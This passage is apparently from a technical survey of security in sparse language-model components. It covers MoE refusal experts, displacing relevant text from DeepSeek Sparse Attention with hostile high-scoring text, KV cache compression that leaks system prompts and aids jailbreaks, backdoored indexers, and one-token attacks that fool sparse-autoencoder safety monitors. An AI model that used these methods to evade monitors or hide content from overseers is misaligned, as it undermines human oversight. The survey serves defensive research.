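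To find out whether the location of the training matters, the researchers gave routed experts the same training in Qwen1.5-MoE. They used a variant of the method that also protects neurons already linked to safety. Three routed experts per layer have about as many trainable parameters as the shared experts:

| Experts trained | Direct requests | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 66.4% |
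| 3 routed | 22.2% | 66.0% |
| 10 routed | 18.8% | 63.7% |
| Shared | 13.1% | 56.5% |
| Shared and 3 routed | 8.2% | 61.8% |

Training the shared experts worked better than training ten routed experts, even though the routed experts have four to five times as many trainable parameters. Training both kinds helped further against direct requests but not against jailbreaks. When neurons were removed from both kinds of expert, training both reduced compliance with direct requests to 4.8%. *SEAL* presents this as the result of adding a router-level defence, but the router wasn't trained. The method has not yet been tested in combination with a defence that stabilises routing.

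### Raising the scores of safety-relevant experts

A simpler defence leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a bonus to the router scores of experts associated with refusals. Yang, Ding and colleagues tested this in *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026) on two models that answer questions about images. On their main benchmark, the larger of two bonuses reduced the average success rate of harmful requests only from 41.3% to 39.4% for Qwen3-VL, and the rate for Kimi-VL stayed at 84%. Qwen3-VL's rate fell more on a separate set of requests, from 57% to 42.5%.

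With the larger bonus, Kimi-VL's score on a general test also fell from 43.0% to 39.5%. The bonus may not have caused this drop, because Qwen3-VL's score rose by a point and the test appears to have had only about 200 questions. Liang and colleagues tested the reverse approach on OLMoE, lowering the scores of experts associated with unsafe answers. This raised the share of harmless answers by only three points for each type of jailbreak and left the general scores unchanged.

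RASA and SEAL had much larger effects, though on different models and tests. Both change what the experts do, whereas a bonus only changes which experts run. If the selected experts don't produce refusals on their own, running them more often won't help much.

### Whether these experts cause refusals

The disabling experiments show that some experts contribute to refusals. Liang and colleagues also restored the original weights of the experts that RASA had repaired, and the share of harmless answers fell from 100% to 31%. Restoring the same number of randomly chosen experts lowered it to 92%. When they copied only the repaired experts into the original model, the share rose from 10% to 74%.

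These tests are weaker evidence than they seem, because RASA had changed only the targeted experts, so restoring random ones mostly changed nothing. The results show where the repair is stored, but not where the model's safety was located before. Liang and colleagues also found that training randomly chosen experts blocked the targeted attack as well as RASA did, which shows that many different sets of experts can learn to refuse. However, training random experts made unnecessary refusals 22 to 72 points more common than RASA did.

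An expert that runs more often on harmful requests may be responding to their topic, because harmful and harmless requests usually differ in topic and routing depends on it. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) notes that raw counts of expert use also contain a lot of noise unrelated to refusals. In *RARE*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) separated topic from behaviour by making models refuse ordinary tasks. On a scale where zero means identical routing, refusing changed the routing by 0.035 for coding tasks and 0.010 for translation. Harmful and harmless requests with matching topics and structure differed by 0.10, compared with about 0.23 for random pairs. When a model refused a harmful request and when it complied with the same request, it used largely the same experts.

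Safety-related information is also spread widely. *SEAL* reports that neurons linked to safety are 63 to 89% as common in shared experts as in routed ones. Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise unsafe requests from the router scores at the prompt's last token. When it used only 8 of Qwen3-VL's 128 experts per layer, it wrongly flagged 8.5% of safe requests if those were the most informative experts and 10.7% if they were chosen at random. A classifier that used the hidden state instead did about as well.

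A few experts probably contribute disproportionately to refusals, while much of the behaviour is distributed across the model. This would explain why disabling those experts weakens refusals without eliminating them. If so, much of the model's safety training may still work after an attacker changes the routing. *MESA* (Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that spreads safety behaviour over more experts, and reports that the model remains helpful.

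A distributed signal is hard to control by adjusting a few experts, but a monitor can still read it. When Yang and colleagues used their classifier to block unsafe requests, the overall error rate, which counts both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals, fell from 33.6% to 4.4% for Qwen3-VL and from 67.8% to 5.4% for Kimi-VL. But Kimi-VL refused 12% of safe requests, up from 3%, and its general test score fell by six points, more than with the bonus. The classifier also missed 14.5% of requests that pair an unsafe image with a harmless question, and 83.4% when its training data left out such requests.

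## Top-k attention and the tokens a model never reads

Top-k attention leaves out parts of the text, whereas a router that skips an expert still lets the model use all of it. Someone who contributes to a long document might therefore hide a passage from the model by adding text that outscores it. DeepSeek has published the scoring rule behind DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), the version of top-k attention in its recent models, so we can work out what such an attack would need.

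### How DeepSeek Sparse Attention selects tokens

As DeepSeek describes it, DSA takes four steps for each new token t:

1. The indexer turns the token into several short query vectors, one for each of its heads, and gives each head a weight.
2. It multiplies each query by the key of every earlier token s. Each earlier token has one indexer key, which all the heads share.
3. It combines the results into a single score for each earlier token.
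4. The main attention reads only the top 2,048.

The score is

I(t, s) = Σⱼ w(t, j) · ReLU(q(t, j) · k(s))

where q(t, j) is the query of head j, w(t, j) is that head's weight, k(s) is the earlier token's key, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists 64 heads and vectors of 128 entries as the defaults for DeepSeek-V3.2.

Suppose two heads have weights of 0.5 and 0.8, and an earlier token's products with their queries are 3 and −2. ReLU turns the −2 into 0, so the token scores 0.5 · 3 + 0.8 · 0 = 1.5. Without ReLU, the score would be −0.1. A poor match on one head therefore can't cancel a good match on another, which helps text that resembles a query in only one respect. However, the formula allows negative weights, and a match on a head with a negative weight lowers the score.

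DeepSeek trained the indexer to imitate the full attention that it replaces. For the first 1,000 steps, DeepSeek trained only the indexer, using the main attention's scores, summed over all heads, as the target. It then switched on the selection and trained the whole model for another 15,000 steps. In this longer stage, the indexer's loss covers only the tokens it selected, so the loss can't directly correct the indexer when it fails to select an important token.

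The indexer imitates full attention well on ordinary text. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the first model with DSA, performed about as well as its predecessor, which used full attention, and scored four points higher on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents. But these tests don't include text written to mislead the indexer.

### Compressed entries and shared selections

DeepSeek's V4 models compress the key-value cache before selecting from it. According to *StreamIndex* (2026), they combine four neighbouring tokens into each entry and select 512 or 1,024 entries for each query. With 512 entries, a query covers about 2,048 tokens, as in V3.2.

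*DeepSeek-V4* describes two other ways for the text to reach a query. Every query reads the most recent tokens without compression, and some layers have no indexer and read the entire text in a much more compressed form. Ho, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention*, count 21 layers with an indexer in V4-Flash and 20 that read a cache with one entry for every 128 tokens. A passage that the indexer misses still reaches those 20 layers as a rough summary.

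The later V4.1-Flash keeps the recent tokens but drops the heavily compressed layers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes how its layers share selections, so a bad selection could affect several layers. Some layers reuse the 512 entries that an earlier layer selected. In the second half of the model, the first indexer scores the whole text and builds a pool of candidates, and later indexers search only that pool. In the paper's example, the pool consists of 2,048 blocks of eight entries, or 16,384 entries. If the first indexer leaves an entry out of the pool, no later indexer can select it. Each block's rank depends on its highest-scoring entry, so one high-scoring entry brings the other seven in its block into the pool.

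### How hostile text takes places from relevant text

Suppose that a user gives DeepSeek-V3.2 ten contracts of 10,000 tokens each and asks about a notice period. One clause in the second contract has the answer. Four of its tokens matter most, and for the current query they rank 50th, 600th, 1,200th and 1,900th among the tokens of the nine honest contracts. All four are within the top 2,048. The author of the tenth contract has filled it with text that resembles questions about notice periods, and some of its tokens outscore the whole clause:

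| Hostile tokens that outscore the clause | Lowest honest rank still selected | Clause tokens the query can read |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,048 | 4 |
| 500 | 1,548 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 1,048 | 2 |
| 2,000 | 48 | 0 |

An attacker needs k − r + 1 higher-scoring tokens to push out a token of rank r. For the clause's highest-ranked token, that is 1,999 tokens, or about 2% of the whole text. V4-Flash has a smaller k, but the attack needs almost as much text there. Displacing an entry ranked 50th takes 463 higher-scoring entries, which at four tokens per entry is about 1,850 tokens.

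The example covers one query in one layer. To hide the clause completely, the hostile tokens would have to push it out of the top k for nearly every token of the answer and in most layers. Information from the clause can also travel indirectly, because later tokens may attend to it and then be selected themselves. An attacker who only wants to mislead the model may do better with a false clause or a direct instruction, which would also work under full attention. Displacement adds a new danger only where a model with full attention would have found the right passage.

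All of this is reasoned from the selection rule rather than tested, so it doesn't show how easily real text could reach such scores in a trained indexer.

### Whether a large key can win

If nothing fixed the length of the key vectors, a longer key would be selected more often wherever its score is already positive. DeepSeek doesn't mention normalising the keys in its description of the V3.2 indexer, but NVIDIA documents a version, based on DeepSeek's official training code, that normalises them with LayerNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset to each entry.

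Before the learned adjustment, LayerNorm gives every 128-entry key a length of √128, or about 11.3. As with RMSNorm, a massive activation can change a key's direction but not its length. The attacker in the contract example therefore needs keys that point in the same direction as the user's queries. Imitating the likely wording of the question is probably the easiest way to get them.

The evidence for the newer models is less complete. *DeepSeek-V4* says that the main attention applies RMSNorm to its queries and compressed entries, but the paper's formulas for the indexer's keys don't include this step. If the code also omits it, keys with large norms could have an advantage in the indexer's selection.

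V4.1-Flash computes its indexer keys by multiplying the main cache entries by a learned matrix. After RMSNorm, a main entry is a vector of 512 numbers with a length of at most about 22.6. If the matrix acts on these normalised entries, a key's length is at most about 22.6 times the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

### What no fast method can guarantee

DSA's indexer reads a key for every earlier token, so its computation still grows with the square of the text's length. Faster methods organise the keys in advance and read only a few for each query. In *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard*, Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) prove, under a standard but unproven assumption, that no such method can work on every input.

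Their theorem concerns a fairly easy version of the problem. A method receives n keys and may spend time up to any fixed power of n preparing them. It then receives a query and a guarantee that one key gets at least a fraction α of that query's attention. It must return a set of keys that together get at least α. Writing out the keys counts towards the time taken to answer the query, so a fast method can't return nearly all of them. The theorem rules out any method that always succeeds in time proportional to n^(1−q), for any fixed q above zero. For example, √n steps are not enough to guarantee success on all long inputs.

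The assumption is the strong exponential time hypothesis, which says roughly that no algorithm for a well-known family of logic puzzles is much faster than trying every combination. The proof shows that a fast method for attention would break it:

1. Take a collection of binary strings and turn each one into a key. Turn a new string into a query, so that strings similar to it get high scores.
2. Many strings may be about equally similar, which would spread the attention out and break the promise. To avoid this, make several copies of the keys and shift each key by a random amount. In at least one copy, a single close match then very probably gets almost all the attention.
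3. Any set that holds a fraction α of the attention in that copy must include this key, and so reveals a close match.
4. Earlier work had already shown that finding close matches this quickly would contradict the hypothesis.

The theorem needs keys and queries of a certain size. Haverbeck and colleagues weight each key by exp(q · k / d), where d is the number of entries in each vector. If no entry is larger than B, then q · k / d lies between −B² and B², and one key can have at most exp(2B²) times the weight of another. The table works out what this means for 100,000 keys:

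| Largest entry, B | Highest ratio between two weights | Largest possible share for one key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.007% |
| 2 | 2,981 | 2.9% |
| 2.4 | about 100,000 | 50% |
| 3 | about 66 million | 99.8% |

If the entries are small, no key can stand out, so there is no important key to hide. For one key to get half the attention, B has to reach about √(ln n / 2), which is 2.4 for 100,000 keys and 2.6 for a million. The theorem applies when B grows at the same rate, √(log n), and d grows as log n. If either grows more slowly, known algorithms approximate attention almost exactly in nearly linear time.

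These hard cases don't need massive activations. Values of two or three, which are unremarkable in a hidden state, are enough, and even smaller values suffice with the more common scaling, which divides by √d. After normalisation, large activations also aren't a reliable way to cause this kind of failure.

The theorem is a worst-case result, so it has limited bearing on real attacks. It guarantees that every fast method fails on some inputs, but those inputs are vectors that encode a hard search problem. Someone writing a document controls only its words, which a trained model turns into highly structured keys. Fast methods can exploit that structure, and Haverbeck and colleagues say that their results leave room for methods that do well in practice. The theorem also describes growth as n increases, so it can't be used to predict the length at which a particular method would begin to fail.

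The theorem doesn't apply to DSA's full scan because the scan is too slow. An operator who replaces it with something faster can't have a guarantee that holds for all inputs. This matters more for security than for ordinary use, because attackers look for inputs that typical text doesn't contain.

### Discarded tokens and leaked instructions

Experiments on cache compression are closer to practice. Compression saves memory by permanently deleting part of the key-value cache, whereas DSA keeps every entry and selects again for each query, so a token it skips now can still be selected later. Compression often happens before the user's question arrives, so the software has to predict which tokens will matter.

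*The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh et al., 2025) tested five compression methods on Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. Each system prompt first told the model not to disclose its instructions, then gave it a task, such as answering in a particular format. The researchers compressed only the system prompt and then asked the model to repeat all its previous instructions.

Without compression, the models mostly kept the instructions secret. As the researchers deleted more of the cache, the models still did the task well but began to reveal their instructions. They leaked the most at intermediate levels of compression, because after heavier deletion they no longer had enough of the text to repeat it. The request contained no jailbreak, so the compression itself had removed the protection.

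The methods deleted more of one instruction than of the other. StreamingLLM, one of the two methods most prone to leaks, keeps the first four tokens and the most recent ones. Suppose a 100-token secrecy instruction comes before a 100-token task, and the software deletes half of the cache. StreamingLLM would then keep four tokens of the secrecy instruction and 96 of the task. Putting the secrecy instruction last reversed much of the damage, but the models then followed the task less well.

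K-Norm, another of the five methods, deletes the keys with the largest norms, because they tend to receive little attention. A hostile token whose key had an unusually large norm would be among the first it deleted. K-Norm treated the two instructions more evenly than the other methods, but it often deleted the wrong tokens within each, so the models leaked and also followed instructions poorly.

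The researchers tried two repairs. One protects a phrase from deletion, in this case the words that tell the model not to disclose anything and to give a fixed refusal. The other deletes the same proportion of each instruction. In the example above, StreamingLLM would keep 51 tokens of the secrecy instruction and 49 of the task. The table shows how much each repair helped when the software deleted 40 to 70% of the cache. The score is the average of two changes, the gain in following the task and the drop in leaked text, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

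| Compression method | Protected phrase, Llama3 | Protected phrase, Qwen2.5 | Equal shares, Llama3 | Equal shares, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| SnapKV | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| TOVA | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| H2O | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| K-Norm | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

A score of 0.22 means the two changes add up to 0.44. Since the models followed the task slightly less well after the repair, leakage under StreamingLLM must have fallen by at least about 0.44. The gains were much smaller for most other methods. When the software deleted more than 70% of the cache, the phrase could no longer be protected because it didn't fit in what was left.

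Both models are fairly small, and the result depends on how strong the secrecy instruction is to begin with. In another test, with system prompts of 3,000 to 4,000 words, the models leaked the prompts even without compression.

### Scoring tokens for safety

Compression can also help jailbreaks. In *AnchorKV*, Ni and Lao (2026) used FastKV, which lets only the prompt tokens with the highest attention scores continue past a chosen layer. They attacked Llama-3.1-8B with AdvPrompter, a language model trained to write jailbreaks. When FastKV kept a quarter of the tokens, the share of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse rose from 29.9% to 63.2% for jailbreaks written with a different model, and from 44.0% to 50.6% for jailbreaks written with Llama itself.

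AnchorKV changes the score that decides which tokens continue:

score = a − λ · ā · h

Here a is the token's usual importance, ā is the average importance, h measures how far the token's key points in a direction associated with harmful requests, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ni and Lao computed this direction by subtracting the average key of harmless prompts from the average key of harmful ones. The typical h for harmful prompts is about 0.33, so with λ = 10 a token at that level loses 3.3 times the average importance. The first four tokens and the most important 30% are exempt, because deleting them would damage the model's answers.

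| Penalty λ | Harmful requests not refused | Average score on long-document tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (FastKV alone) | 68% | 47.6 |
| 1 | 15% | 47.5 |
| 10 | 13% | 46.6 |
| 30 | 13–17% | 45.6 |
| 100 | 55% | 44.8 |
| 300 | 78% | 43.7 |

A moderate penalty made the model safer than it was without compression and reduced performance on ordinary tasks only slightly. Without compression, the model had failed to refuse 29.9% of requests in the earlier test. A very large penalty made it less safe than FastKV alone, which Ni and Lao attribute to the loss of too much of the prompt. Refusals were identified only by phrases such as "I apologize", so some of the failures at high penalties may be garbled replies that contain no harmful help.

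It isn't clear why the penalty works. Ni and Lao suggest that jailbreaks succeed under compression because the attack's wording attracts attention and the harmful words are dropped, which leaves the later layers with too little evidence of harm to trigger a refusal. But AnchorKV removes even more of the tokens that look harmful, so by this explanation it should make jailbreaks more successful. Perhaps the model can't carry out a request once enough of it is gone. The results in the table come from one model, one kind of jailbreak and a single random seed. An attacker who knew the harmful direction could also search for wording that avoids it.

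Compression also doesn't reliably protect against hostile data already in a cache. *HIJACKKV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that compression doesn't prevent an attack in which one user's hostile text alters the stored version of a harmless passage, which the service then reuses for someone else.

### Reserving places for trusted text

The repairs for cache compression suggest similar ones for top-k attention, although the calculations below are derived and haven't been tested. The simplest repair is to reserve places for the system prompt and the user's question, which would keep hostile text from displacing the operator's instructions. A 500-token system prompt would fill about a quarter of V3.2's 2,048 places in every selection. Reserving places wouldn't protect the clause in the contract example, because nobody knows in advance which part of a document will matter.

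Giving each document an equal share of the places would protect the clause better. Each of the ten contracts would get about 205, and the hostile one could fill only its own. But when only one contract is relevant, the model would read about 205 of its tokens instead of up to 2,048. A looser rule could cap each document at half of the places. The hostile contract could then take 1,024, and the query could still read two of the clause's four important tokens. Both rules require the software to know where each document begins and ends, and an attacker who can supply several documents gets several shares.

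### Sampling at random and searching exactly

A model could also read a random sample of the tokens that the indexer rejected. An attacker can't predict which tokens the sample will include. The sample leaves the original selection intact, unlike the random replacements that spoiled answers in the defence against *SparLeak*. If many rejected tokens each matter a little, the sample gives a good estimate of their combined effect, and statistical methods can bound the probable error.

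A sample is much worse at finding one short passage. Suppose hostile text fills all 2,048 places and the model reads 1,000 of the remaining 98,000 tokens at random. Each of those remaining tokens has about a 1% chance of being read. A 200-token clause has an 87% chance of contributing at least one token, but on average it contributes only two, too few to convey what the clause requires. If the sample misses a token that deserves most of the attention, the sampled tokens look alike and the estimated error may also be too small. This agrees with the hardness theorem, since no small sample can reliably find a single dominant key.

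Another approach is to ensure that the search misses nothing. *StreamIndex* divides the keys into tiles, keeps the k best from each tile, and merges the results. This loses nothing, because any entry in the overall top k must also be in the top k of its own tile. It saves memory but still computes every score. *AttentionIndex* (2026) aims to avoid the exhaustive search and measures success by recall, the fraction of the full search's top k that the faster method also finds.

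High recall protects against search errors but not against bad scores. If hostile text holds 2,000 of the top 2,048 places, a search with perfect recall returns all 2,000. To check whether the selection is sound, an operator has to compare it with something other than the indexer's own ranking.

In Declarative Attention, a method by Ho and colleagues, the model states in its written reasoning which segments of about 2,000 tokens it needs, and the software restricts its attention to those. This avoids a separate scoring module. Across 15 long-document tasks, the method reduced the number of tokens read by 45.8% for Gemma-4-31B and 19.6% for Qwen-3.6-27B, and lowered accuracy by 1.4 and 2.1 percentage points respectively. An operator can read the model's statements to see which document it relied on. Hostile text might still persuade the model to request the wrong segments, but the request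 would be visible in its reasoning.

### An altered indexer

An attacker who publishes a modified checkpoint wouldn't need to write high-scoring text. The indexer has its own weights, so the attacker could change only those. For instance, a backdoored indexer might stop selecting the system prompt whenever a trigger appears. This attack, too, is inferred from the design. As with altered experts, comparing the weights with the original model's would reveal the change but might not show whether it was malicious.

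An operator could check for both hostile text and an altered indexer by repeating a comparison from DeepSeek's training on a small sample of live requests. The first training stage compared the indexer's scores with full attention. If the selected tokens normally receive 95% of the full attention but only 40% for some request, the indexer has missed important tokens. Full attention takes a lot of compute on long texts, so the operator could check only a fraction of requests and might miss a rare trigger. The check also can't detect hostile text that scores as high in the main attention as it does in the indexer.

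## Sparse-feature monitors under small input changes

A sparse autoencoder used for monitoring usually sits outside the model, so the monitor reads the latents while the model keeps using its original hidden state. An attack on the latents can therefore change what an overseer sees without changing the model's answer much. Ideally, the attacker wants a harmful request that the monitor does not flag but the model still interprets correctly.

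### How a monitor uses latents

The simplest monitor watches one latent and raises an alarm when it switches on. A monitor can also combine many latents, as Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, did to recognise harmful prompts:

score = Σ w_f · a_f + b

Here a_f is the value of latent f, w_f is a weight learned from labelled examples, and b is a constant. The monitor raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Companies have begun to use monitors of this general kind. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) cites a report by the interpretability company Goodfire on deploying SAE-based detectors of personal data at Rakuten.

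Suppose a monitor uses three latents. One responds to weapons and has a value of 0.9, another responds to avoiding the police and has a value of 0.6, and both have a weight of 1. The third responds to fiction and has a value of 0.4 and a weight of −0.5. With b = 0, the score is 0.9 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.3, which is above a threshold of 1.0.

An attacker could hide a feature by switching off the police latent, which lowers the score to 0.7. An attacker could also add a false feature. Raising the fiction latent to 1.2 lowers the score to 0.9, so there is no alarm even though both warning latents are unchanged. False features can also trigger alarms on harmless text and waste reviewers' time. The most ambitious attack replaces the whole set of active latents so that a harmful request resembles an unrelated harmless one.

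### Changing one token

Li and colleagues tested all three attacks on pretrained autoencoders. They used Gemma2-2B and Gemma2-9B with JumpReLU, and Llama3-8B with TopK. The texts came from four datasets, and each pair combined a text to attack with an unrelated one:

| Dataset | Text to attack | Unrelated text | Typical length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Harmful request | Harmless request | 10–20 |
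| AG News | Business headline | Sports headline | 5–10 |
| SST2 | Positive film review | Negative film review | 10–20 |
| Art & Science | Art or humanities | Science or technology | 20–30 |

Each attack could replace one token or add one at the end. The researchers tried every position separately and averaged the results, so an attacker who picks the best position should do better than the reported average.

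To compare two texts, they took the k most active latents of each and calculated

overlap = (latents in both sets) / k

where k is the number of latents that the unrelated text activates. If k is 5 and the two sets share two latents, the overlap is 40%. This measure ignores how active the latents are and treats them all as equally important, whereas a monitor may depend on only a few.

Changing one token reduced a text's overlap with its original latents to roughly 20 to 30%. Changes meant to imitate an unrelated text nearly doubled the overlap with that text. In one example, a business headline shared 27% of its latents with a sports headline before the change and 61% afterwards. This is well short of matching the whole set, but even a harmless rewording shares only about 70% of its latents with the original, so an attacked text can resemble an unrelated one almost as closely as it would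 resemble a reworded version of itself.

Individual latents were also easy to manipulate. The attacks succeeded on over 60% of the selected latents, and on about 90% when the aim was to switch one off. They consistently failed to switch on the latents with the lowest activations. Li and colleagues think many of these are dead, meaning no input activates them.

The latents that switched off weren't all close to the cutoff. One fell from fifth place to roughly 53,700th among about 131,000 latents. The new token probably changed the hidden state's direction, since a change in length alone is unlikely to cause such a drop. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) proves that small enough shifts leave the selection unchanged in autoencoders too, but this guarantee doesn't cover shifts this large.

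The attacks also worked on the Gemma autoencoders, whose latents don't compete for places because JumpReLU uses fixed thresholds. The TopK autoencoder belonged to a different model, so the study can't show whether TopK or JumpReLU is safer.

An attacker may not need a copy of the exact model. Texts designed to change the latents of one model also changed those of another, though less strongly. Attacks worked at several depths. In deeper layers, disrupting the original set of latents was easier, but imitating the latents of a particular text was harder.

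### Comparison with a linear probe

The changed texts might have altered the model's understanding, in which case the autoencoder would only be reporting a real change. To check this, Li and colleagues trained linear probes on the same models' hidden states. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. Each probe recognised one general property of the text and was at least 90% accurate on the original examples. The table gives the increase in missed cases, in percentage points, on 600 attacked texts per probe:

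| Property | Gemma2-2B | Gemma2-9B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Business news | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Positive review | 4.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Art or humanities | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The hidden states therefore still contained the information, which suggests that the weakness lies in the sparse representation. But the probe and the overlap measure test different things. The probe detects whether a headline is about business, which rarely changes when one word does. The overlap measure counts every change in a large set of latents, including many unrelated to business. It would be fairer to compare the probe with a classifier trained on the latents for the same task.

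The attacks also targeted the latents, not the probe, so the result doesn't show that the probe is robust. A latent in a JumpReLU autoencoder is much like a linear probe with a threshold. The main difference is that the encoder learns its weights by reconstructing hidden states, while a probe learns from labelled examples. Nothing in this design makes the probe harder to attack. Other activation-based monitors have failed when attacked directly. In *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026), a hidden-state probe and two text-based monitors each missed at least 79% of the harmful replies.

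Probes trained on a model's raw activations may still do better than classifiers trained on a sparse autoencoder's latents when the test data differ from the training data. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports this advantage both before and after the researchers improved the autoencoder's training.

### Changes without an attacker

Some of the change in the latents comes from ordinary sensitivity to wording. Li and colleagues had a language model make 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. The average overlap with the original text's latents was 66% to 73%, depending on the model and autoencoder. A synonym swap therefore changed about 30% of the set, compared with 70 to 80% for an attack.

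None of the synonyms switched off a selected latent. For this test, the researchers had selected each text's most active latents, which are usually far from the cutoff. Latents far from the cutoff also rarely dropped out in Huang and colleagues' rewording tests on GPT-2. The synonyms didn't switch on any of the selected low-activation latents either, but this is weak evidence of stability because even the attacks couldn't activate them.

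A latent can also miss relevant text without an attack. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a latent, then checked whether the latent responded. They examined an autoencoder with about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents with a clear meaning, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those responded to at most a fifth.

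Human reviewers who didn't know where each text came from judged 79% of the new texts that a latent missed to be indistinguishable from its usual examples, compared with 83% of real examples. An attacker could therefore evade some latents by finding wording that they already miss. Larger autoencoders had lower average sensitivity, at 92 to 94% with 65,000 latents and 85 to 87% with a million.

Tian and colleagues found that autoencoders with more active latents per token were more sensitive, whereas Huang and colleagues found that raising k made rare latents less stable. The results probably differ because the two studies chose their examples differently. Tian and colleagues started mostly from texts that activate a latent strongly, and the lower cutoff that comes with a larger k makes it easier for similar texts to activate it too. Huang and colleagues included every text on which a latent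 was active, and a lower cutoff adds many barely active cases.

Mei and Ma trained monitoring classifiers on latents from Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B using 1,200 prompts, then tested them on prompts with ordinary changes: irrelevant context, different formatting or small edits. Between 4.2 and 9.5% of decisions changed, far less than the overlap results might suggest. A classifier that combines hundreds of latents can tolerate changes in many of them if the changes are small or cancel out.

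In all 27 autoencoders that Mei and Ma compared, added context and formatting changes moved the latents more than small edits did. An attacker who can add a sentence or reformat a prompt may therefore have more influence than one who can change only one token.

A latent's effect on the score is its weight multiplied by its change, so a heavily weighted latent has no effect if it stays the same. Latents that repeatedly changed in the same direction had about twice as much effect as those with the largest weights. Restoring about 20 of these consistently changing latents to their original values reversed 72% of the errors. To find weak points, operators therefore need to test how latents respond to changed prompts as well as inspect the weights.

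### How far the results apply to real monitors

The attacks by Li and colleagues are strong evidence that latents can be manipulated, but the study doesn't include a working monitor or test whether the models would carry out the changed requests. The researchers read some of the models' summaries of the texts and found that the substituted tokens rarely appeared in them, which suggests that the meaning often survived. But replacing a word in a harmful request could still spoil the request.

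Several choices in the experiment make large changes more likely. The texts had only 5 to 30 tokens, so one token was between 3 and 20% of the text. In a prompt of several thousand tokens, changing one word would probably matter less. The main tests also read the latents at only one position, after adding the words "The previous sentence is about" to the end of the text. In a smaller test without the added words, changing an earlier word switched off two latents with clear meanings at the tokens that normally activate them. However, these latents responded to verbs, not to anything related to safety.

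The models date from 2024 and have at most 9 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to today's largest models. On the other hand, Li and colleagues used a single GPU and expect a longer search to find stronger attacks.

### Training more stable autoencoders

Huang and colleagues tried to stop latents from dropping out when a text is reworded. Their method trains the autoencoder on pairs of texts with the same meaning. If a latent is active for the original, training pushes its score on the reworded text above those of the latents just below the cutoff. The table compares this with other training methods on GPT-2:

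| Training method | Rare latents that stay active | Reconstruction error | Latents that ever activate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.5% | 0.88 | 96.7% |
| Widen the gap at the cutoff | 42.8% | 3.58 | 73.2% |
| Match the two sets of active latents | 65.5% | 0.89 | 96.6% |
| Keep active latents above their competitors | 70.7% | 0.89 | 96.7% |

Widening the gap made the autoencoder worse in every respect. Keeping active latents above their competitors worked best. On new texts the gain was smaller, from 46.7 to 55.5%, and nearly half of the rare latents still dropped out. The method added 1.7 percentage points on Qwen2.5-1.5B and made almost no difference on Gemma-2-9B. Huang and colleagues tested only rewording, not attacks.

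*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) offers a mathematical guarantee instead. Its training objective includes a penalty on large latents, with strength λ. The proof implies that

change in latents ≤ s / (2λ) · change in hidden state

where both changes are vector lengths and s is the most that the decoder can stretch a vector. If s = 2 and λ = 0.5, the latents can't move more than twice as far as the hidden state. The guarantee has two weaknesses as a defence. It applies to the best possible latents under the objective, which a trained encoder only approximates, and one changed word might move the hidden state a long way. A larger λ tightens the limit but also shrinks the latents, so a smaller movement may be enough to switch one off.

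Li and colleagues suggest denoising to separate reliable latents from unreliable ones, and say their attacks could help identify the unreliable ones. But if about 90% of active latents can be switched off, a strict filter might leave too few for a useful monitor. Another clean-up method handles the strongest direction in the activations separately from the latents. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares autoencoders that do this with standard ones by training classifiers on their latents to recognise properties such as sentiment and news topic. This measures how useful the latents are on ordinary text but doesn't test how hard they are to manipulate.

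### Combining positions, layers and detectors

Reading latents at every token would make some attacks harder. In a model that processes text from left to right, changing a token can't affect the hidden states before it. If an attacker changes the tenth token of a prompt, the latents at the first nine positions stay the same. The attacker has to change an early token or hope that the text before the change doesn't reveal the harmful purpose.

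Checking more positions also creates more false alarms. If a latent wrongly activates on one token in a thousand, and the errors are independent, a 500-token prompt has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. Averaging over positions reduces this problem but can hide a warning that appears on only a few tokens. These conclusions follow from how the models work and haven't been tested in a defence for SAE monitors.

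A monitor can also combine several layers. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) describes a detector of malicious instructions planted in documents, which raises an alarm only if enough layers agree. Suppose it checks five layers and needs three to agree, and a harmless text's distances from being flagged in those layers are 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.4 and 2.0. A disturbance smaller than 0.9 can push at most two layers over their limits, so it can't cause a false alarm. This guarantee covers changes to hidden states, and a small change to the text may disturb them by more than 0.9.

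The number of layers that must agree also determines which kind of attack is easier. If all five layers flag a harmful text and three are needed for an alarm, an attacker has to mislead three layers to hide it. If one layer is enough, the attacker must mislead all five, but misleading any one layer causes a false alarm on harmless text.

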